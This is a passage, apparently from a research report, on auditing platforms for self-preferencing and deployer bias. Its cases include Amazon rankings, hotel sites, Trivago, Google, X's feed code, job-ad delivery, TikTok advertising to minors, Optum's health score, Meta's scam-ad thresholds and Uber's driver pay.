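Raval also simulated a neutral Buy Box. If Amazon treated sellers that use its delivery service the same as its retail arm, the retail arm's share of Buy Boxes would fall by half a percentage point. If it also treated sellers that ship their own goods the same way, the share would fall by 7.2 points, and default prices would fall by 0.6 percent on average. The bigger effect comes from favouring Amazon's delivery service, which sellers pay to use, and an auditor who looked only for favouritism towards Amazon's own goods would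 miss it. The simulation assumes that sellers would keep the same prices and delivery methods, although many would probably change them.

In their 2024 study, Dash and colleagues asked 200 people which offers they preferred for 60 products where Amazon had become the default seller without having the lowest price. Participants chose Amazon's offer 31 percent of the time, whereas Amazon had been the default seller more than 80 percent of the time. That gap doesn't apply to Amazon's whole range, because the researchers picked cases in which Amazon was more expensive. Participants also weren't spending their own money, so they may have cared less about reliable delivery.

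The same study found that Amazon's seller ratings, which shoppers and auditors both use to judge quality, favour sellers that use its warehouses and delivery. Amazon strikes out some complaints about deliveries it handled itself, and these no longer count towards the seller's rating. It had struck out more than half of these sellers' reviews with three stars or fewer, but none for sellers that shipped their own goods. In India, the United States and Germany, sellers using Amazon's service had lower ratings than the others once the struck-out reviews were counted. An audit that relies on the displayed ratings will therefore attribute some of Amazon's favouritism to seller quality.

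### Why the Amazon audits differ

The audits measured different parts of the site against different benchmarks.

| Audit | Neutral treatment means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Markup | Brands take first place in proportion to their share of listings | Amazon's brands took over three times their share |
| Farronato and colleagues | Products with the same visible features rank alike | Amazon's brands ranked 3.8 places higher |
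| *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* | Similar products are equally visible across all searches | Amazon Basics was 46 to 50 percent less visible |
| Waldfogel | Products with the same basic features rank alike | Amazon's products ranked 24 places higher, with a fall in late 2023 |
| Dash and colleagues (2021) | Sponsored lists match what shoppers view | Amazon's batteries appeared 11 times as often |
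| Raval | Offers with the same price and seller quality have an equal chance | Rivals' offers counted as 16 or 46 percent dearer |

The evidence that Amazon favours itself is most consistent where it fills a reserved space or picks a default. Findings on ordinary search results conflict, and each depends on how well the researchers measured what makes a product attractive.

Favouritism of this kind may harm rival sellers more than shoppers. In the experiment reported in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025), shoppers whose browser extension hid Amazon's brands switched to products that were similar in most respects and did not search any harder. For a seller, a difference of a few places in the ranking can determine whether a product is worth making. One kitchenware seller told The Markup that he dropped a planned product after learning that most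 of his competitors would be Amazon brands.

### Hotels that charge less elsewhere

Booking.com and Expedia typically earn a commission of 10 to 15 percent when a guest books through them. They earn nothing if the guest finds a hotel on their site and then books it more cheaply on the hotel's own website. Their contracts used to forbid hotels from undercutting them in this way, but since 2013 several European authorities and parliaments have restricted or banned such clauses. A booking site could still discourage hotels from offering lower prices elsewhere by moving those that do down its list.

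Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger (2018), in *Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, tested whether a hotel's price on other websites affects its rank on a travel site. They collected daily search results for 250 cities in 13 countries between July 2016 and January 2017, and used the comparison site Kayak to find the prices of more than 18,000 hotels on other websites. Their benchmark was a ranking that puts the best hotels for travellers first. In such a ranking, a hotel's price elsewhere should not affect its position, because it doesn't change how good the hotel's offer is on the travel site.

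On both Booking.com and Expedia, a hotel charging a given price ranked lower when it charged less elsewhere, especially if the difference was around 10 percent or more. The researchers compared each hotel with itself at different times, so its location and general quality could not explain the result. They also considered whether poorly ranked hotels were cutting their prices elsewhere to fill rooms. If so, a poor rank should predict lower prices elsewhere later, but they found no systematic pattern of this kind.

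The booking sites could produce this result just by ranking hotels by expected commission, without any rule about other websites' prices. Suppose a €100 room earns a booking site €15 in commission, and 10 percent of the people who see the offer book it (the figures are invented). Each view is worth €1.50. If the hotel cuts the price on its own website to €90, some guests will book there instead. If only 6 percent now book through the booking site, each view is worth €0.90, and a less suitable hotel worth €1.20 per view will rank above it.

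Expedia told hotels that their rank depended partly on how their prices compared with those on other websites. Booking.com had promised European authorities not to base its ranking directly on such comparisons, so whether it did so matters legally. Hunold and colleagues controlled for past bookings, but these are only a rough guide to how likely people are to book today. To determine whether Booking.com kept its promise, somebody would have to examine its algorithm.

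### Payments for the top offer on Trivago

A court obtained that kind of evidence in the case against Trivago. Trivago compares the prices that different booking sites charge for a hotel, and it displayed one offer per hotel far more prominently than the rest. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued it in 2018 for misleading consumers. The benchmark was easy to choose because Trivago's advertising gave the impression that the site would quickly identify the cheapest rate. The experts only had to determine whether the prominent offer was the cheapest one for that hotel, not which hotel deserved to come first.

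The ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* reports that a more expensive offer appeared at the top in 66.8 percent of listings. The figure comes from Trivago's own data. An outsider could have estimated it by saving pages and comparing the prices on them, but could not have found out why the more expensive offers were at the top.

According to the appeal judgment of the Federal Court of Australia, the experts in the Trivago case were able to examine which factors determined the top offer, how much weight each had and whether the algorithm removed some offers beforehand. They also examined how important each booking site's payment per click was, and how often the top offer came from the site that paid Trivago most. The payment proved to be a significant factor, as the law firm Ashurst notes in its summary of the case.

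Trivago's records also showed that nearly 93 percent of clicks went to the top offer, RNZ (2022) reported. According to ACS's *Trivago fined $44.7m for highly misleading pricing*, 57 million clicks between December 2016 and September 2019 went to top offers that were not the cheapest, earning Trivago about A$58 million. The judge put consumers' losses at around A$30 million.

In April 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million. The New Daily (2022) reported that the ACCC had asked for A$90 million and Trivago had proposed A$15 million, an amount the judge thought companies would see as an "acceptable cost of doing business". The penalty was smaller than Trivago's income from the clicks in question, although Trivago would have earned some of that money even with an honest ranking.

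### Internal evidence on Coupang, Google and Amazon

In June 2024, South Korea's competition authority announced a fine of about 140 billion won (roughly $100 million) against the online shop Coupang. It found that Coupang had fixed at least 64,000 of its own products at the top of search results between 2019 and 2023. An outside auditor might have suspected this after seeing products that never moved in the rankings. But the authority also found that more than 2,000 employees had written at least 72,000 reviews of Coupang's private-label products. Outsiders would have struggled to tell that the reviewers were employees, and an audit that used these reviews to measure quality would have understated the bias. Coupang replied that every retailer decides which products to display prominently, and it challenged the decision in court.

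The European Commission's 2017 case against Google's shopping service also combined what any user could see, Google's service at the top of the page, with evidence that only Google held. The Commission analysed about 1.7 billion search queries, along with traffic figures and internal documents. It found that Google's algorithms demoted rival services, and that even the highest-ranked of these appeared on average only on the fourth page of results. The traffic figures mattered legally because EU competition law does not ban self-preferencing outright, so the Commission had to show an effect on competition. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024.

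The Digital Markets Act makes a case against self-preferencing easier to prove, because it bans the practice in rankings regardless of its effects. Google reserved certain visuals and filters for its own services, which was one of the grounds for the European Commission's fine of July 2026. Outsiders could have documented this with screenshots alone, but they would have needed Google's data to show whether those services ranked highly on merit.

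Some of the evidence about Amazon comes from former employees and leaked documents. JT Meng, who managed some of its private-label products, told The Markup about a practice called "search seeding". Staff copied a competing product's search rank so that a new Amazon product would appear directly below it, often for six months or longer. Meng said the product always fell in the rankings when they stopped, and that Amazon no longer allowed the practice by the time he left in 2016. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) cites an October 2021 Reuters investigation, which reported that internal documents showed Amazon rigging search results for its own brands. Amazon denied the claims.

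Outside evidence was enough to show that Amazon's brands took a far larger share of first places than of listings, that its advantage shrank in late 2023, and that hotels ranked lower when they charged less elsewhere. Only internal records showed how much weight Trivago gave to payments and that Google had exempted its own service from demotion. The FTC will also need such records to prove its claim that Amazon knew the rival products were better.

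## Testing social media feeds and the delivery of advertisements

A social media company financed by advertising makes more money the longer people keep looking, because it can show them more advertisements. TikTok took in about €21 billion in 2024, most of it from advertising, according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026). Much of what holds people's attention is what they came for, but they also stop to look at quarrels and alarming headlines they would rather not have seen. An auditor who suspects that a feed serves the company at its users' expense therefore has to find out both what the algorithm promotes and whether users want it.

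### How a feed scores a post

A feed algorithm typically predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways, such as liking it, replying or lingering on it. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Twitter, now called X, published its feed algorithm in March 2023. It gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025).

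Changing a single weight can reverse the order of two posts. X's published weight for a reply fell to 5.0 in August 2026. The table applies the old and new reply weights to two invented posts and keeps the other weights at their 2023 values.

| | Like | Retweet | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.097 | 0.080 |
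| Provocative opinion | 4% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Li and Gao point out that the platform predicts what users will do, whereas the weights express its judgement of what each reaction is worth. An auditor with the right data can check the predictions against what users did, but a weight has no correct value, so a company can easily choose one that suits its own interest.

### The audit of Twitter's feed

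Milli and colleagues audited this feed in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone, how it made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

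The chronological feed shows what people would see from the accounts they chose to follow, without any ranking. The last question adds a second benchmark, since people may follow an account without wanting everything it posts. The table shows how far the algorithm's feed differs from the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological feed vary.

| Outcome | Difference |
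|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's algorithm clearly promoted angry and hostile tweets, but participants liked its selection very slightly better overall, and it made them feel a little happier as well as angrier. They preferred the chronological feed's selection only for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the company gained from it. However, those experiments measured the effect of the whole feed and do not show that unwanted political tweets kept people there.

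The researchers also re-ranked each person's tweets, about 20 in all, by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the tweets the algorithm chose. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, while hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A feed that followed users' wishes more closely might therefore be more one-sided.

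This exercise had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, so it is a rough guide to what a platform with millions of posts could do. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Their stated preferences may also partly reflect what they think they ought to want.

### What later studies of X found

X has since rebuilt its feed, which by 2026 ranked posts with a model based on its chatbot Grok. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feed partway through these changes, in September and October 2024. They asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with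 an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with people's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern, perhaps because they often replied to disagree. An algorithm that gives replies a high weight would then show people more of what they object to. The data on this point are limited, since only 6.8 percent of the 961 likes, reposts and replies recorded from 149 people were replies.

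Li and Gao interpret replies in the opposite way. They class likes and retweets as instant reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. Among tweets with the same total engagement in their data, replies made up 33 percent of engagement for tweets linking to unreliable sources and 46 percent for those linking to reliable ones. They then simulated a feed that holds a tweet back unless it is likely to draw enough replies and quotes. The simulated feed showed fewer tweets from unreliable sources and lost no engagement. Changing the weights alone did little or made the problem worse.

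If Epstein and colleagues are right about replies, a ranking rule that gives replies a high weight could also promote posts that make people angry enough to answer. An auditor therefore can't tell from the weight alone whether the rule serves users.

The feed may also influence politics. Nature Asia (2026) reports that in an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political opinions more conservative, and that the effect persisted after they returned to the chronological feed. By contrast, Meta's experiments around the 2020 US election found no significant effect of its feed algorithms on polarisation. A political effect is evidence of deployer bias only if it benefits the company or its owner, and an experiment on users' opinions does not measure that benefit.

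### Reading X's source code

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) looked for such mechanisms in the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had made public by September 2025. They started from the finished timeline, traced each decision back to the code and data that produced it, and noted wherever this led to something X had not published. They also checked whether the current feed still used each component.

The published files include filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses, but these filters are in code from 2023 that the 2025 feed no longer runs. They would be a clear case of deployer bias if they were still active, so checking whether the code was in use prevented false accusations. In all, Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to missing settings in such abandoned code.

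The 2023 code also explicitly favoured paying customers. If an author had a blue checkmark, which X sells by subscription, the code multiplied the scores of their posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for other viewers. By 2025 X had removed or stopped using these multipliers. However, the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input, and X did not include the model in this release. X could therefore still favour subscribers, but outsiders cannot tell from the release whether it does.

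Bekavac and Mayer found 13 components missing from the published code that the feed uses. They include the trained ranking models, the instructions that tell Grok how to label posts as spam or low quality, and the real values of 30 ranking weights. The published files set all 30 weights to zero, and the live system loads its own values from elsewhere.

X has published more in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. The first version, in January 2026, left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Release notes from X (2026) describe a version in May that outsiders could run with a pre-trained model. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that on 13 August the company added the working weights and the code that filters posts. The headline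 translates as "copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", which is one of the more surprising weights. It could reflect the company's interest in growth, since someone who copies a link may be about to bring other people to X, but a person who bothers to share a post probably also found it worthwhile.

Some of the earlier criticism no longer applies because outsiders can now calculate how X combines its predictions, but they still need to know how the model makes them. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that biased training data could produce a biased model, whatever other factors the system considers. In July 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the live feed runs on the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

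An auditor can do more with a runnable model than with code alone. If X's newer model receives the author's subscription status, the auditor could score the same post twice, changing only that status. A higher score for subscribers would be direct evidence of favouritism in the published model. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes a new tool that lets active users download a record of any labels X has applied to their account or posts. To test the live system, the auditor could ask volunteers with and without subscriptions to donate these records, then compare them.

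### How advertisements reach an audience nobody chose

Advertisers choose a target audience, but the platform decides who in that audience sees each advertisement. It holds an automatic auction whenever it has space to fill, usually weighing both the advertiser's bid and the predicted chance that the user will respond.

In an invented example, a sawmill offers $1 per click for a job advertisement aimed equally at men and women. If the platform predicts that 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women will click, showing the advertisement to a man is worth 2 cents and showing it to a woman is worth 1 cent. If the best competing advertisement is worth 1.5 cents, the platform shows the job to every man in the audience and to no women, although the predicted click rates differ only twofold. Even when both groups are equally likely to click, the sawmill will win more of the auctions for men if other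 advertisers pay more to reach women.

In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements could be skewed by gender even when the target audiences were identical. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male, and those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female. To test whether users' reactions caused the skew, the researchers made some images almost fully transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still recognise the picture. Delivery remained skewed, which suggests that Facebook's algorithm was analysing the images automatically.

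These results did not show whether the audiences differed because the jobs required different qualifications. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing advertisements for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed in gender balance. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where most were women. On Facebook, the Domino's advertisement reached a larger share of men than the Instacart one. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

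In June 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to reduce differences in sex and estimated ethnicity between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who actually see it. It introduced a system for this in January 2023 and later extended it to advertisements for jobs and credit. The figures from 2019 and 2021 therefore do not show how Meta delivers such advertisements today.

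The paired advertisements are strong evidence of unequal delivery, but weaker evidence that the algorithm favours the platform. A platform earns more by filling each space with the most valuable advertisement, and an advertiser who pays for clicks may be satisfied too. The people harmed are those who never see the job. To measure the platform's gain, an auditor would need the competing bids, which only the platform has.

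### Advertisements shown to minors on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from using profiling to choose advertisements for users they know to be minors. The Act counts something as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. The ban therefore does not cover a video in which a manufacturer pays an influencer to praise a face cream.

Solarova and colleagues tested both kinds of advertising on TikTok in December 2025. They created pairs of accounts with the same interest, gender and German location, one with a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. For ten days after the initial searches, each account followed much the same routine as Pecher and colleagues' TikTok accounts, liking every video that matched its interest. A vision-language model then classified the advertising in each video from three still images. The researchers checked 113 videos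 by hand and agreed with the model's classification about 90 percent of the time. They dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because the model had trouble classifying those videos.

The six remaining accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. The adult accounts received 515 advertisements that TikTok was paid to show, and the minors' accounts received 28. The interests of two of the three adult accounts had a statistically significant effect on the topics of these advertisements. The minors' accounts showed no consistent sign of profiling, although 28 advertisements are too few to rule it out.

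The minors' accounts also saw 237 promotional videos by creators or brands, 223 of which lacked the label that TikTok requires. The researchers measured how closely these videos matched an account's interest by taking the share on that topic and subtracting the corresponding share for accounts of the same age with other interests.

| Interest | Minor: matching share | Minor: difference | Adult: matching share | Adult: difference |
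|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 92% | 86 points | 64% | 60 points |
| Fitness | 89% | 84 points | 92% | 67 points |
| Gaming | 93% | 93 points | 88% | 87 points |

Solarova and colleagues describe the profiling of minors on TikTok as five to eight times stronger than the profiling in formal advertising to adults, but that figure compares different kinds of video. For promotional videos alone, the differences are 84 to 93 points for minors and 60 to 87 points for adults, which is little evidence that TikTok singles out minors.

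The matching may also have nothing to do with advertising. An account that likes every beauty video will get a feed full of beauty videos, and some of their makers will be selling something. If 90 percent of the ordinary videos in the same feeds also matched the account's interest, TikTok would be treating promotional videos like any others, whereas a much lower share would mean it was promoting commercial content in particular. The study used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so the results could also reflect the peculiarities of single accounts. Its significance tests also treat videos from the same account as if they were independent.

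The audit shows how a legal definition affects a company's incentives. TikTok largely stopped showing minors the advertisements the law covers, presumably at some cost. It has less reason to find unlabelled promotions, which can hold users' attention even though TikTok isn't paid to promote them.

### Does a feed that maximises engagement work against its users?

People engage with things they enjoy, so a feed can make money by maximising engagement without working against its users. Critics of social media often argue that such a feed must serve the company against its users, but to show this they need evidence that the algorithm promotes posts people do not want and that the company gains from this. The Twitter audit provides the first kind of evidence for political tweets, but users slightly preferred the ranked feed as a whole, which counts against the broader claim.

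Maximising engagement doesn't always favour divisive content. In the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues, accounts interested in vaccines or climate change tended to drift towards neutral videos, and personalisation was stronger for cooking than for most of the polarising topics. US politics was the exception. Neutral videos may be popular, or TikTok may deliberately limit some topics. Auditors therefore have to test each platform and topic instead of inferring the result from what the algorithm is designed to maximise.

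Companies can also reply that annoying users is bad business. Suppose a change to the feed raises viewing time and income per user by 3 percent, but the share of users who leave each month rises from 2.0 to 2.1 percent (the figures are invented). The average user used to stay for 1/0.020 = 50 months and now stays for 1/0.021 ≈ 47.6. Total income per user, measured in months of the old income, falls from 50 to

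1.03 × 47.6 ≈ 49.

The company loses about 2 percent in the long run, although a two-week experiment would have shown a gain of 3 percent. If departures rose only to 2.05 percent, the company would still gain slightly.

Some evidence supports this reply. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. They also cite an experiment in which moving hostile posts down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much those people liked and shared posts. They consider these results far from conclusive. Companies also have few survey answers compared with clicks, which makes users' stated wishes harder to predict and helps to explain why engagement still dominates ranking.

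If promoting unwanted posts in a given feed harms both the company and its users, it is a mistake rather than deployer bias. This argument is weaker for a platform that people can't easily leave because their friends, customers or readers are there. They may dislike the feed and stay anyway, in which case the company keeps the extra advertising income and only the users are harmed.

Outsiders can ask users what they want, but they rarely learn how a change to the feed affects revenue over a year or more. Companies can measure both in their own experiments. The strongest evidence that a feed favours the company running it would be a record that the company rejected a version because it reduced viewing time, even though users rated it more highly.

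## Testing classifiers and prices that affect individuals

A search page shows many products side by side, so an auditor can ask why one ranks above another. A loan applicant sees only one decision, and a shopper sees only the price they are shown. To find a pattern, an auditor has to collect decisions about many people, and companies usually keep these confidential, partly for good privacy reasons.

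Even with a full set of decisions, an auditor may not be able to tell which were right. For example, a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Test accounts are also less useful here. An auditor could send a lender pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail, but giving a lender false information may be illegal, and an invented person has no credit history. Much of the evidence about these systems therefore comes from records obtained from companies, their customers or their workers.

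### A health score that predicted cost

Many large American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer et al. studied one such algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* identifies the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while enrolment for those between the 55th and 96th depended on their doctor, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

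The hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, but the model had learned to predict the cost of their care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with about 26 percent more chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile. Because access to care was unequal, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that Black patients' costs came more from events such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes, so the same spending could indicate a more serious illness.

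The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new models on the same records, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-scoring group when the label was cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Obermeyer et al. could test the label because their dataset contained the scores, their inputs and what later happened to the patients. HealthExec quotes them as writing that outsiders without the training data, objective and prediction method "can only guess" at the mechanism. The hospital used the algorithm, so it had the scores in its own records. An auditor who cannot get data from the company that built an algorithm may therefore do better to ask one of its customers.

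The study is strong evidence of a racial disparity but weaker evidence of deployer bias. The patients had risk-based contracts, under which a hospital typically loses money if care costs more than expected, so a score that predicts cost suited the hospital's finances. But cost is also a convenient label because insurance records already contain it. The researchers did not measure what the hospital gained. To test for deployer bias, an auditor could check whether the programme left out equally ill patients whose care offered the hospital smaller savings. The result also comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limitation that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out.

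### Paid prompts in medical software

Software that holds patients' records can prompt a doctor during a visit, for instance to consider a treatment. It has to classify patients, because only some should trigger the prompt. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied such software, admitted taking illegal payments from an opioid maker to influence what doctors prescribed.

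Practice Fusion asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create a prompt that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. It promoted the deal by promising a good return from the extra prescriptions. The opioid maker's marketing department provided the money and helped design the prompt. The settlement identifies the opioid maker only as "Pharma Co. X", according to the law firm Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020).

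The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made similar arrangements for thirteen other prompts. It said drug companies had helped choose the medical guidelines behind the prompts, set the criteria for showing them and in some cases written the text, and that the prompts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion settled these civil claims without a finding of liability. Of the $145 million it agreed to pay, about $118.6 million was for civil claims, some of which concerned false statements about what its software could do.

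Prosecutors established that the company sold influence over the prompt and expected it to work, but not how many extra prescriptions resulted. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored prompts, but they would have written some of them anyway.

A doctor who used Practice Fusion's software could have entered fictional patients and compared the prompts with published guidelines. Prompts that recommended opioids too readily would have looked suspicious, but careless design could also have produced them. An auditor would have needed evidence of the payment to distinguish deliberate bias from carelessness. The agreement with prosecutors required Practice Fusion to publish documents about its conduct and to have an independent body approve any sponsored prompt before doctors saw it.

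### How sure Meta had to be before banning an advertiser

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95 percent certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported this in November 2025 from leaked internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the article and its follow-ups. By the threshold formula, a 95 percent threshold means treating banning an honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one active.

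That ratio is only a rough guide, because Meta also charged suspected fraudsters below the threshold more to win an advertising auction. These "penalty bids" made fraud less profitable, but Meta also earned more from each scam advertisement it still sold. According to Meta, scam reports fell in tests, and overall advertising revenue fell slightly.

A wrongful ban can ruin a small business, so Meta could have had reasons other than revenue for its ban threshold. Other documents are better evidence that revenue affected its decisions. In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost more than 0.15 percent of total revenue, or about $135 million. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any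 regulatory settlement. That income was about 26 times the limit on the vetting team.

Meta also treated large customers more leniently. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because a company that runs thousands of advertisements will collect more mistaken strikes than one that runs ten. An auditor with the data should compare strikes per advertisement.

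In the documents, Meta projected that 10.1 percent of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods of all kinds. The documents also contain a separate estimate of about $7 billion a year for a narrower category, scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10.1 percent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. That fall could mean that there were fewer scams or that users had given up reporting them. Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid user reports about scam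 messages, according to a 2023 document.

Two US senators responded by asking the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In December 2025 Reuters published a second article, about advertisers in China. Scams and other banned content had brought in 19 percent of Meta's advertising revenue from China, and a special team cut that share to 9 percent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped other measures that had worked in internal tests, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent. When a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies whose accounts carried many of the banned advertisements, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Meta's chief executive had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

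No external audit had found the threshold or the revenue limit. Horwitz did run one outside test, using agencies that resell access to Meta's platforms to buy advertisements that promised a weekly return of 10 percent. More than 20,000 people saw them. The test showed that obvious scams could get through, but it did not show whether Meta's systems had failed to recognise them or had given them a score below the threshold.

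### Uber drivers and the share of the fare they receive

For years Uber kept a fixed share of each fare in Britain, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask, so they cannot work out Uber's share of the fare.

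Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got round this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by using the drivers' own data. Under data protection law, people in Britain can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, made these requests for 258 drivers, who donated the results. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The files did not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

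After the change, Uber's average share per trip was still 25 percent, which supports its claim that the share had remained stable. But the median rose to 29 percent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber also took a larger percentage of more expensive fares, so its share of total fares was higher than its average share per trip. For example, if Uber took 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, its average share would be 25 percent, but it would keep £17 of the £50 passengers paid, or 34 percent.

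The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver but before its other costs, rose 38 percent, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. Binns and colleagues mention adjusting hourly pay for inflation but do not mention adjusting this amount, so rising prices may account for part of the increase.

Drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour after inflation, counting the time they spent waiting for a job. Among the 114 drivers with data from the year before and the year after dynamic pricing began, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall, because the number of drivers and the demand for rides changed at the same time. Drivers with complaints may also have been more likely to sign up for the study.

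The researchers also trained a model on one year's trips and tested how well it predicted drivers' pay in the next. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and below 0 for a model that does worse than always guessing the average. The score was 0.84 for 2022, −54 for 2023 and 0.89 for 2024. Auditors can use this method to detect unannounced changes to a company's pricing formula. They should still look for other explanations, because the score also fell sharply in 2020, when the pandemic changed how people travelled.

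Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). In December 2024, Uber had begun to show drivers a weekly average of its share, but not its share of each trip. Uber subtracts passenger discounts and certain fees when it calculates its share, and the researchers did not, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Britain's Trades Union Congress later used the study in a report on dynamic pay and concluded that the system "reduces pay", a stronger claim than the data support.

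### Different prices for the same groceries

Volunteers can also reveal price differences by looking up the same products at the same moment. Three American organisations used this method to test Instacart, which delivers groceries from other companies' shops. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in September 2025 at two Target and three Safeway stores. In each test, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 products to their baskets, mostly during a video call, and sent in screenshots. Where possible, they chose to collect the order at the store so that delivery could not affect the price. Of 437 participants, 193 submitted complete and correct records.

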